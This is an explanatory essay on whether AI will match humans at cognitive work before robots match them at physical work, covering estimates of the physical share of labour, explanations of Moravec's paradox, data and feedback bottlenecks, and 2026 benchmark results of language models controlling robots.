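# Human-level AI before human-level robots: the evidence, and the consequences for science and the economy

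## What the claim says and how much work is physical

Many forecasters expect AI to match people at computer work before robots match people at work that needs a body. The earlier milestone is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means an AI system that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as people can. If the forecasters are right about the order, machines will be able to write software and plan experiments for some time, perhaps decades, while people still do most of the building, nursing, cooking and repair. The length of that period matters for wages and growth, and also for science, because most experiments require manual work.

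Two results from November 2026 illustrate the contrast between intellectual and physical work. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On November 25, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

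The comparison is a little unfair to robots because it used general-purpose models with only five practice runs per task. Robots whose makers train them for housework do better. Scientific American described 15 household challenges set by Benjie Holson, who expected them to take years. Within months, a robot from Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter. By December, robots had also made some progress on laundry. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) counted folding a single towel among the hardest things robots have learned to do so far.

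No one doubts that machines can beat people at particular physical jobs. A crane, for example, can lift more than any person. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Lee about when AI could keep itself going without human labour, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR says that people automated some physical tasks in the 1700s, some in the 1800s and more in the 1950s. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) observe in *How exposed is work to robotics?* that the robots of past decades were mostly programmed machines for structured, repetitive factory tasks. Specialised robots now drive passengers as well.

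People have repeatedly predicted general-purpose robots, but these have not arrived. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects such predictions. One Wall Street analyst, speaking to TIME in 1983, expected personal robots to find a proper market in about a decade, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. The claim that human-level AI will come before human-level robots is about general physical skill, meaning the ability to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen or building site and do whatever needs doing there.

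### Three dates

"Robots at human level" can refer to three different events, and people often disagree about robots because they have different ones in mind.

- The **controller date** is when software can run a robot's body as well as a person could run that same body. (A controller is the software that decides a robot's movements from what its sensors report.)
- The **body date** is when someone has built a body that can do what a human body does, with comparable hands, balance and stamina.
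- The **fleet date** is when enough cheap, durable robots exist to matter to the economy.

Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, helps to show whether a failure comes from the robot's software or its body. If a person can load a washing machine using the robot but the software can't, the problem is the software. If a practised operator also fails, the likely cause is the robot's hands, its sensors or the connection. Neither result helps much in predicting when fleets of robots will be in use, which depends on factories, prices and repair.

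Someone can accept the expected order for one of these dates and reject it for another. Cotra leans towards thinking that humanoid robots are not very useful today because of their "brains" more than their bodies. A person who agrees, and expects progress in general AI to supply the brains, should put the controller date close to AGI, perhaps with no gap. The same person can still expect a long wait for the fleet, because an economy that relied on humanoids would need many millions of them, and Cotra puts current production at thousands or tens of thousands.

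Timothy B. Lee, the journalist on the other side of the debate, mostly has doubts about the later stages. As Cotra recalls, he wrote that AI might well have the cognitive abilities within ten years but not enough bodies to operate. Lee thinks today's robot hands fall far short of human ones, and that most of the work would remain even after a good prototype. He estimates it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion robots that are cost-effective and easy to repair. If the prototype arrived in 2035, robots would reach those numbers between 2045 and 2055. So two people could agree that software will soon drive robots well and still be decades apart on when robots will do most physical work. A statement like "robots are ten years behind AI" is ambiguous unless the speaker says which of these milestones they mean.

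### Cognitive and physical work

Cognitive work is work whose inputs and outputs can all pass through a computer, so a remote worker could do it. Physical work requires a body or a machine on site, however much thought it also needs. The difficulty of the work doesn't affect which category it belongs to.

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu (2025) draw the line in nearly the same place. They divide the economy into an "intelligence" sector, whose tasks people can do virtually, and a physical sector. An older scheme in labour economics separates cognitive from manual jobs. Kording and Marinescu count every manual job as physical, but also some highly cognitive ones, such as surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching. A surgeon needs years of study but also has to be in the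 room, or have a machine there.

Teaching combines cognitive and physical work. AI may be able to write excellent lesson plans, but pupils also benefit from having an adult present who keeps order. Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, note that school districts that taught remotely during the pandemic had significantly worse outcomes. Anthropic's labour market research likewise counts teachers as less exposed to AI than people whose whole job is remote, because AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom.

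The split can run through a single task. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Economic Reach*, take an entry from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations: "diagnose and repair heating systems". They treat the diagnosis as digital work that takes judgement, and the repair as mentally simple work that takes hands in unpredictable surroundings. To keep the two apart they score every activity on separate scales. The cognitive scale runs from looking something up to making an original discovery. The physical scale has five levels:

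- purely digital work
- sensing or moving around, without handling particular objects
- handling objects in a setting that engineers can control
- handling objects in a variable setting
- fast coordination of perception and movement, where a five-second pause would cause failure

Sorting recycling by hand scores low on the cognitive scale and high on the physical one, while drafting a legal brief is the reverse. Picking strawberries is routine, unskilled work for a person, but it is at the fourth physical level because every berry has a different shape and bruises under slightly too much force.

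These scores involve judgement and do not always look consistent. The heating engineer's diagnosis counts as purely digital, while a chiropractor's activity "diagnose medical conditions" is scored as being as physical as strawberry picking. One could argue for scoring diagnosis either way, since someone has to look at the boiler, but a doctor can diagnose many things from a scan.

Teleoperation complicates the definition of cognitive work. A person driving a robot from another city uses a computer to receive camera images and send commands. Read literally, the definition therefore includes driving robots, and an AGI that could do everything a remote worker can do would drive them as well as any remote human driver. For bodies that people can operate from a distance, the controller date could not be later than the date of AGI. The simplest fix is to count driving robots as physical work, since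 a machine still has to be where the job is. Under the literal reading, the controller date is settled by definition, and only the body and the fleet remain open to debate.

### How much work is physical

The best-known estimate of how much work can be done remotely comes from the first months of the pandemic. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) found that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs earned 46 percent of US wages. The other 63 percent of jobs, which earned 54 percent of wages, involve some work on site.

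Dingel and Neiman reached the 37 percent figure by ruling out occupations that can't be done at home. They used O*NET's surveys of workers' conditions and activities, and chose 15 answers, any one of which would rule an occupation out, such as working outdoors every day or rating the handling of objects as very important. They call 37 percent an upper bound because the rule ignores anything that would only make working from home difficult. The rule also makes errors in both directions. It classifies childcare workers as able to work from home and travel agents as unable to, the reverse of how Dingel and Neiman classified them by hand.

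Kording and Marinescu use a much higher number for remote work, 60 percent of workers at the height of the pandemic, citing research by Barrero and colleagues. Part of the difference is probably due to the unit, because the Council of Economic Advisers (2025) describes the Barrero, Bloom and Davis series as the share of full paid days that people worked from home, not the share of workers who did. Layoffs in restaurants and shops would also have raised that share by removing on-site days from the total. Dingel and Neiman cite surveys of workers from the same spring that gave lower figures, with nearly half of respondents working from home in the first week of April 2020 and 35 percent working entirely from home in May.

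Later estimates mostly count tasks or hours. Epoch AI, a research group, had the language model GPT-4o label every task in O*NET and found that people could do about 34 percent of them remotely. In only 13 percent of occupations could people do all five of the most important tasks remotely, so the other 87 percent have at least one important task that somebody must do in person. If remote tasks were scattered at random across occupations, the 13 percent figure would be about half of one percent (0.34 to the fifth power), so remote tasks tend to cluster in the same occupations.

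The consultancy McKinsey estimates that non-physical work takes up about two-thirds of US work hours (reported in Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga arrive at 40.2 percent of labour time, but they count only work that is purely digital, within the reasoning ability of current AI, and free of professional or legal barriers. Their figure is therefore a minimum for the digital share, since it leaves out digital work that is too hard for current AI or restricted by regulation.

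| Source | What it counts | Share that is not physical |
|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | US jobs | 37% (46% of wages) |
| Kording and Marinescu | Telework at the pandemic peak | 60% |
| Epoch AI | Tasks in O*NET | 34% |
| Epoch AI | Occupations whose five main tasks are all remote | 13% |
| McKinsey, in Robotics and Automation News | US work hours | about 67% |
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | US labour time that is digital, within AI's reach and unregulated | 40.2% |

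Much of the spread in estimates comes from the unit researchers count. A nurse's record-keeping adds to the non-physical total if they count hours but not if they count whole jobs, because the nurse still has to come in. Cut-offs also leave out the non-physical parts of some tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) treats a task as outside AI's reach if more than half of it is physical or has to be done in person, so if a task is 60 percent physical, the 40 percent done at a desk isn't counted.

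The other source of disagreement is what counts as work that can be done remotely. Dingel and Neiman's method codes 98 percent of the 8.8 million US teachers as able to work from home, which seemed sensible in April 2020, when many of them were doing so. If teachers are instead counted as unable to work remotely, as Kording and Marinescu's definition requires, the 37 percent falls to about 31. Epoch AI suggests that this shift in standards explains much of the gap between its results and the 2020 study's. That is plausible, but Dingel and Neiman also weight their figure by employment, while Epoch AI's 13 percent is a share of occupations, so small and large occupations count equally.

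In the United States, physical work takes up about a third of working hours on McKinsey's count, and roughly 63 to 69 percent of jobs need someone on site. The hours figure is the better guide to how much labour time AGI could free up, while the jobs figure better indicates how many workers it could replace outright without robots. The physical share is often higher in other countries. Dingel and Neiman put the share of jobs that people could do from home above 40 percent in Sweden and the United Kingdom but below 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey. All of these figures describe work that people still do, so they barely reflect the physical tasks that machines took over long ago. Epoch AI notes that farming once made up most of the economy in many countries and is now 1 to 2 percent of US output.

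The people who do the remaining physical work are largely not the people AI affects most. Sartor and colleagues ranked 22 families of jobs by how closely the abilities they require match what robots might one day do, then compared the result with an existing ranking for AI. The two rankings are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect reversal). Construction and extraction ranks first for robots and last for AI. By their count, 43 percent of US workers are in industries with high exposure to AI and 18 percent are in industries with high exposure to robots. The 18 percent doesn't measure physical work, since schools and hospitals count as having low exposure to robots even though most of their staff have to be present. Exposure to AI rises with pay and educational requirements, while exposure to robots falls. If AGI arrives well before capable robots, the first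 jobs it can take over will tend to be the better-paid ones.

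## Why reasoning was automated before manual skill

The pattern is much older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, describes which skills came first but doesn't explain why. The reason matters for forecasting because some proposed causes could disappear within a few years and others could last for decades.

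### The evolutionary argument

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. People therefore see and move so well that they don't notice any effort, but are bad enough at abstract thought that a machine doesn't need to do much to beat them. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) gives arithmetic as the example. A person doing sums by hand uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second, while a computer does the same job with as few switches as possible.

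He also estimated how far behind computers were at the old skills. The retina processes a million regions of an image about ten times a second, and a robot's computer needs a few hundred instructions to process each region once. Matching the retina would take over 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). He scaled this figure up by weight to get almost 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, an extrapolation he called risky. Research robots had run on about 1 MIPS for decades. In 1980, one of them, the Stanford Cart, took five hours to cross 30 metres.

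On this account, robots should improve as computing gets cheaper. Moravec put the shortfall in computing power at a factor of a million, or 20 doublings, which would take two to three decades at the rates he had seen. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have enough power in the 2020s, and he was roughly right about chips. In the Epoch AI newsletter issue *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) estimates that the brain performs 100 trillion to 10,000 trillion operations a second, similar to one H100, a common AI chip. Moravec's figure is at the bottom of that range. Since robots still can't do what people do, either the estimates are far too low or something besides raw computation is missing.

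Moravec expected human-level reasoning to arrive last. He thought robots with roughly a lizard's mental powers might be doing simple chores by 2010, followed by robots like mice and then monkeys. General abstract reasoning would come in the fourth generation, because he thought a program's symbols meant nothing until a robot's model of the physical world connected them to real things. Language models have since reached research mathematics without going through any of those stages.

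In Erdil's restatement, evolution contributed a way of learning skills rather than the skills themselves. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to store at one byte each, while the human genome holds about 400 megabytes by his count. The genome is therefore too small to contain the skills, but it can specify the brain's layout, its way of learning and some instincts. Each person has to learn to see and grasp. Erdil argues that leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain and much more data, so wherever people still do better, the brain must have better learning algorithms.

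Evolution should have produced such algorithms only for skills that are both old and valuable for reproduction. General reasoning is too new. Basic communication is old, but Erdil thinks it was under little selection pressure, because being good at it is not much use when everyone else is bad at it. In his view, the result seems paradoxical because people judge a task to be hard when the best performers are far ahead of the average. Strong selection removes such differences, so a skill that evolution has optimised heavily looks easy.

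In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research early, and to take longer to automate the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He did not put teachers and pharmacists in the later group, because their jobs require physical presence but little dexterity. His forecast for mathematics has held up well. Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a computer has checked it.

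### The missing training data

A simpler explanation is that people have left an enormous written record of their thinking and almost no record of the forces and movements of their hands. Someone who explains online how to open a stuck jar doesn't record how hard each finger presses.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, made the best-known estimate of the gap in training data between large models and robots. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. To be useful in the same way, robot data has to combine video with the commands that moved the robot, and the largest such dataset at the time was about one year long.

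The first number is easy to reproduce roughly. *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026) takes 15 trillion tokens as typical for training a leading language model, a token being a word or part of one. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. Then:

- 15 trillion tokens ÷ 1.3 = 11.5 trillion words
- 11.5 trillion words ÷ 300 = 38 billion minutes
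- 38 billion minutes ÷ 526,000 minutes in a year = about 73,000 years

That is reading without sleep. At 220 words a minute it would take 100,000 years.

The amount of robot training data has grown since Goldberg wrote. *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026) lists training sets for several robot models, ranging from about 600 hours to about 20,000 hours (2.3 years). For *PrimeSim* (2026), researchers pooled 30,110 hours (3.4 years) of demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, some of them simulated. The 73,000 years of text is still about 21,000 times as much.

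Hours may not be the right unit. An hour of robot video contains far more raw data than an hour of reading, but most frames are nearly the same as the one before. Variety also matters. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, had collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million parcels. That is far more than the "largest" set in his comparison, but it all came from a narrow range of jobs.

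Researchers can get data on manual skill from several sources. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands. But Goldberg says it is hard to recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture, when an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it. Teleoperation gives exact records but is slow. As he said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), eight hours of work produces only eight hours of data. People can also work with instrumented tools, such as the RAI Institute's handheld grippers, which match the robot's own and can record force as well as movement.

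If data is the main obstacle, robots should improve first at the jobs that generate a lot of it, regardless of how long ago the skills involved evolved. Goldberg's examples of robot taxis and parcel sorters fit this prediction, because they collect data while they earn money and their makers use it to improve them. The results of *RoboHarness* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) fit less well. Simulated robots tried to pick up 100 different objects, and models trained on more robot data scored no higher than agents built on general language models. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the language models' broader knowledge of the world. The robots only had to lift an object five centimetres, but the result suggests that text can replace some of the missing robot data.

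### Feedback from trying

Practice may matter as much as examples. A computer can run code or check a formal proof as soon as a model has written it, so developers can set enormous numbers of copies of the model to work on such problems at once and train on the successes. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) lists the cost of this kind of reward signal among the factors to consider when predicting which tasks AI will learn.

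Physical attempts take time. If a robot needs two minutes to fold a towel and shake it out again, it can make at most 720 attempts a day, so a million attempts would take almost four years. A thousand robots could finish in a day and a half, but someone has to buy and repair them, and put things back when an attempt goes wrong. Mistakes can also be dangerous. Oana Jinga, a co-founder of the warehouse robot company Dexory, pointed out that a chatbot's error stays on a screen until a person acts on it, while a robot "could hit somebody" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*).

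Rare failures are especially slow to learn from. Moravec found that buyers of industrial mobile robots wanted six months between mistakes and rejected machines that got stuck after a month of working well. At one mistake every six months, observing ten mistakes takes five years of robot operation.

A robot also has to work out why it failed. *LEAF* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told language models the physical cause of their failure at a robot task, then let them try once more. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 14 of 15 cases and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 in 11 of 18. Some of those retries would probably have worked without the hint. Still, the stronger model could usually fix the problem once it knew the cause, while the weaker one more often made errors in the movement itself.

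The feedback explanation predicts slow progress in cognitive work that no one can check quickly, such as legal argument or running a company, and fast progress in physical skills that robots can practise easily. It therefore doesn't divide tasks neatly into cognitive and physical. Robots can practise walking and backflips easily because simulators reproduce these movements well enough for training. They reproduce contact between fingers and objects much less reliably.

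Robot makers have had more trouble with hands than with legs, which is a problem for the evolutionary argument. If older skills were harder to reproduce, legs should have given them more trouble, because by Moravec's own dates amphibians were walking on land 370 million years ago, while the first primates appeared less than 65 million years ago. A defender could reply that walking on two legs is recent, or that selection on hands was unusually strong. But without an independent measure of selection pressure, that reply could explain almost any result.

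### Reacting in time

Someone who has tripped can't stop and think the way a mathematician can. The fifth physical level on Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's scale covers activities where a five-second pause would cause failure, and large language models often take that long to answer.

A post by the company Rerun, listed on Backlist (2026), gives typical rates for a robot's sensors: 10 to 30 camera images a second, 100 to 200 joint readings, and 1,000 readings from motion sensors. A controller that responds to every joint reading has 5 to 10 milliseconds to respond to each one. A model that takes two seconds to respond misses at least 200 joint readings. Qu and colleagues list this delay and the need to issue commands at high frequency as problems to solve before their system can run on real hardware.

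Engineers can get around part of the problem by splitting the work between a language model and a faster program. Qu and colleagues describe a robot that picks an object off a moving conveyor belt. The language model writes a short program that tracks the object and keeps the gripper at the right distance, then only supervises. The reaction-time explanation predicts that language models will do best where the surroundings are still, or where a simple, fast program can handle the motion. Tasks that need judgement and speed together, such as catching a patient who starts to fall, should be automated later.

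### The range of tasks

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, gives three reasons for expecting AI to automate cognitive tasks first, two of which resemble the arguments above. One is that documents, meeting notes and possibly screen recordings show how people do office work, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive. The other is that virtual tasks avoid the complications of the real world.

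The third reason is that cognitive tasks are less wide-ranging than manual ones, especially in areas like AI research. This is a good reason to expect AI research to be automated early, but a weaker reason to expect AGI before capable robots, because AGI by definition covers essentially all cognitive work, which is also very wide-ranging.

### The case against treating it as a law

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that no one has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI. He says AI researchers have instead generalised from the tasks that interest them.

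Narayanan sorts tasks into four groups to show how this misleads. Tic-tac-toe and measuring the brightness of an image are easy for both people and machines, so no one discusses them. Predicting stock prices and reading undeciphered scripts are hard for both, and few serious researchers work on them. The other two groups are tasks like football, which people find easy and robots don't, and tasks like searching the web, where machines have the advantage. Anyone who looks only at these two groups will see a strong negative relationship between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for machines, even if there is none across all four.

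He also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked in small worlds with complete rules, such as stacking blocks, and failed outside them. Reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox. Reasoning may not be a separate skill. Computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox, improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to apply deep learning, whose main ideas dated from the 1980s.

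The criticism about selection is right, so the paradox can't serve as a general rule for predicting what AI will do next. People have also stretched the paradox as AI has changed. An Epoch AI podcast discusses agency and common sense as modern examples of it, though neither has much to do with manual skill.

The expectation that AI will automate cognitive work before physical work is narrower, and it concerns jobs that exist whether or not AI researchers find them interesting. Sartor and colleagues started from an ordinary list of occupations and found that jobs requiring more education are more exposed to AI. Their scores measure how well AI's abilities match a job rather than how well AI performs it, so the study isn't the test Narayanan asks for, but it avoids the bias he describes.

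Narayanan is less convincing on reasoning itself. He calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth, but within a year Alpöge, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He also suggests that reasoning depends on having a way to check the answers. That idea has held up better, because mathematics is the field where computers can check answers most completely.

His critique doesn't undermine the explanations based on data, feedback and reaction time, since none of them depends on a general link between what people and machines find hard. They would apply even to a skill that evolved recently. The critique does weaken the evolutionary explanation. People may have unusually good learning algorithms for their hands and eyes, but vision, an ancient skill, was hard to automate for decades before progress became rapid. Forecasters can therefore learn little from a skill's evolutionary age about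 how long it will take to automate.

### How long the gap would last

Money can fix the shortage of robot data. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates how long it would take to collect 2 trillion tokens, the size of the training set for the language model Llama 2, if a robot produces ten useful tokens a second. One robot would need over 6,000 years, or about 70,000 after allowing for downtime and dull footage. A thousand robots would need 70 years. If simulation and human video each reduced the need for robot data by a factor of ten, the job would take 0.7 years and cost around a billion dollars. Collecting 15 trillion tokens, the size of today's training sets, would take the same operation about five years.

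The weakest assumption is that the two factors of ten multiply. If human video and simulation lack the same data, such as what happens when a gripper touches an object, robots have to collect it themselves, and the estimate moves back towards 70 years unless the fleet grows. There may be money for larger fleets. Lichtenberg reports nearly $12 billion of venture investment in humanoid companies so far in 2026, more than double the previous full-year record, and Jinga says the companies she has met are building "robot gyms" to collect data.

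Experts who agree that robots need more data still disagree about how long it will take to collect. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued in a podcast from the Association for Advancing Automation that collecting it in the real world is more practical than many researchers assumed. Developers can deploy robots, record what happens, improve the model and repeat. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he gave 2030 as his median date for robots that run a household on their own. Goldberg said in September 2025 that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive in the next ten years. He wants to combine learned models with conventional engineering so that robots can enter paid work sooner and start collecting data.

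Money helps less with feedback. It can pay for more robots to practise at once, but it can't speed up physical events such as a towel falling, and testing whether a machine runs for months without trouble still takes a lot of machine time. If feedback is the main obstacle, the gap between reasoning and manual skill should close unevenly, with short, safe, repeatable tasks automated first. Reaction time looks like a smaller obstacle, at least where a fast program can take over the movement.

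If robots need much more computation, supplying it would take longer. Forethought estimates that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and that algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. If human-level manual skill needed 1,000 times more computation than is now affordable for a robot, better chips alone would close the gap in 20 years. Improvements in both chips and algorithms would close it in about seven. If a learning algorithm is missing, it is harder to predict when researchers will find it, because no one knows how much work that would take.

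If robots mainly lack data, the gap could close a few years after companies decide to pay to collect it. It could take longer if robots lack a good enough hand, because companies would first have to design one and learn to manufacture it. Forethought thinks robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, so a tenfold improvement would take about three to 13 years.

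## What language models can do when they control robots

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, on September 3, 2026. The company promoted it for coding and operating computers, but people soon posted videos of it slicing cucumbers and solving a simulated Rubik's Cube. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. It painted well by the fifth attempt. Astra also briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark of robot manipulation, ahead of models built specifically for robots. Roboticists were surprised because they had mostly used language models to plan what a robot should do and had left the movements to other software.

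### Three ways to use a language model

Google's SayCan system, from April 2022, used a language model only as a planner. If someone asked the robot to clean up a spill, the model broke the request into steps such as "obtain a rag" and "navigate to the spill". General knowledge helped with this, such as the fact that a placemat makes a poor rag. A separate program turned each step into movements, which was harder. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Benjie Holson, who set the 15 household challenges, likewise says of a robot making tea that "ordering the steps is the easy part."

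Vision-language-action models do both the planning and the movement control in one network. Google announced the first, RT-2, in July 2023. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares it to GPT-3, the 2020 model that first showed how many tasks a single language model could do. Google took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model took an instruction and a camera image and produced numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. RT-2 coped fairly well with unfamiliar situations, but Williams notes that the largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second.

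Physical Intelligence's π0 and its successor π0.5 are of the same type. Holson says the company teaches a robot a new task by having someone perform it by remote control hundreds of times, then training a model on the recordings. The company's robots inserted a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, though he had assumed both tasks would require force sensors.

People who control a robot with GPT-6 Astra can skip this training. They give the model camera images, the robot's current position and a list of commands it can send. The model replies with a target for the gripper or a short program. Conventional software works out how each joint must turn, the robot moves, and the model receives new images before its next reply.

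Earlier language models had also controlled robots by writing code, with mixed results. The Decoder describes an agent, CaP-Agent0, that matched or beat human-written programs on four of seven tasks using only low-level building blocks. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several models on robot bodies that included an arm, a simulated humanoid and a real robot dog, with controls ranging from direct motor commands to higher-level instructions. In another test with a robot dog, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks people had completed, which included working out how to connect to the robot, but it still had trouble moving a beach ball precisely.

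### Choosing the right commands

How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on the kind of command it can give. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. Astra succeeded in 9.7 percent of attempts when it had to give the angle of every joint, 15.6 percent when it chose one gripper position at a time, and 18.1 percent when it told the gripper which way to move and how far. Letting Astra decide how many movements to plan ahead, from one to four, raised the success rate to 20 percent. Astra seems to reason better about where the gripper should go than about how to bend the arm to get it there.

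Commands can also be too general. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, used Astra to run a real two-armed robot that had to select objects. When Astra could only choose from preset motions, it succeeded in 25 percent of attempts at an easy version of the test. When Astra controlled the movements itself, it succeeded in 90 percent of attempts at a harder version, compared with 30 percent for conventional robot software. The robot did only one type of task, and Toropov published the results for Toloka, which sells data for training AI.

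Cai and colleagues also combined Astra with π0.5, which they had trained on RoboDojo's tasks.

| Who controls the simulated robot | Success on RoboDojo | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| Astra sets goals and π0.5 moves | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| π0.5 proposes moves and Astra reviews them four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
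| π0.5 proposes and Astra reviews, after studying demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

The setup in the second row is close to the SayCan design, and it did no better than π0.5 alone. Better plans didn't help when the software carrying them out kept failing. The large improvement came from letting Astra accept, change or reject each movement that π0.5 suggested. But this arrangement is expensive. The most successful combination cost around $19, based on the researchers' rule of thumb of about a dollar per million tokens.

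### Simulated homes and workplaces

Artificial Analysis began testing language models on real robot arms in October 2026 and on a simulated humanoid in November. The humanoid was a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

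Success rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. In every navigation attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. But the models got a dish into the dishwasher rack in only five of 90 attempts, and none managed the laundry. The need for precision alone doesn't explain these failures, because fitting a part onto a cart also requires it. The laundry was also soft, and the dishes had to be carried to a rack and released without falling out of place.

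新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) describes a harder test, Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on November 28. Its designers rebuilt real workplaces in simulation and gave nine models 16 complete jobs, such as making bubble tea or scanning goods at a till. The models got roughly the information a new employee would have, but no step-by-step instructions, and had one attempt at each job.

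In one version of the test, each model controlled two free-floating grippers and a movable camera. Fable 5.2 finished 5 of the 16 jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 finished 2 and GPT-6.2 Astra finished 1. With so few attempts, the difference between Fable and Astra could partly be luck. In the other version, the same nine models controlled a simulated two-armed robot on wheels, with real limits on how its joints could move, and none of them finished any job. The models could sometimes work out a whole job, but not when they also had to position the robot's base and keep its arms within reach of the objects.

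The test also shows how errors add up over a long job. Opus 5.5 could do 48.75 percent of the 80 subtasks when each started from a correct setup, but it finished only an eighth of the whole jobs. A model with an independent 48.75 percent chance at each step of a five-step job would finish about 3 percent of such jobs. Opus did better than that, probably because some jobs were easier throughout. In a whole job, though, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a robot that doesn't press the ground coffee firmly enough makes the next step harder.

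Fable's successes were slow, and it averaged about five hours and 54 million input tokens per job. Unlike most of the other models, it spent 38 percent of its actions in the long jobs writing code or handling files, including processing images to see more clearly. GPT-6.2 Astra spent almost all of its actions moving the robot or looking around.

Success in simulation would mean little if the physics were wrong, so the exam also ran GPT-6 Astra's programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag on real arms. They succeeded in 85.6 percent of attempts, and the success rate for each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. This supports using the simulator for short tasks, but small differences between simulation and reality would have more chances to matter during a complete job in a real café.

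### Very high scores under generous conditions

Cai and colleagues reported much better results when they looked for the upper limit of GPT-6 Astra's performance on 12 simulated benchmarks. The model scored above 95 percent on tabletop work and humanoid manipulation, 87.3 percent on DexJoCo, which tests skilled hand movements, and 81.9 percent on RoboDojo. These scores were far above the best published results.

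The tests changed the usual rules in two ways. Beforehand, Astra could study the demonstrations that developers normally use to train a robot model, and write itself instructions, reference movements and code. Studying demonstrations raised its success rate from 70.8 to 90.8 percent on four humanoid tasks. During most of the tests, Astra could also take up to ten times as many steps as the benchmark normally allows. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo, because it often noticed that it had missed and tried again.

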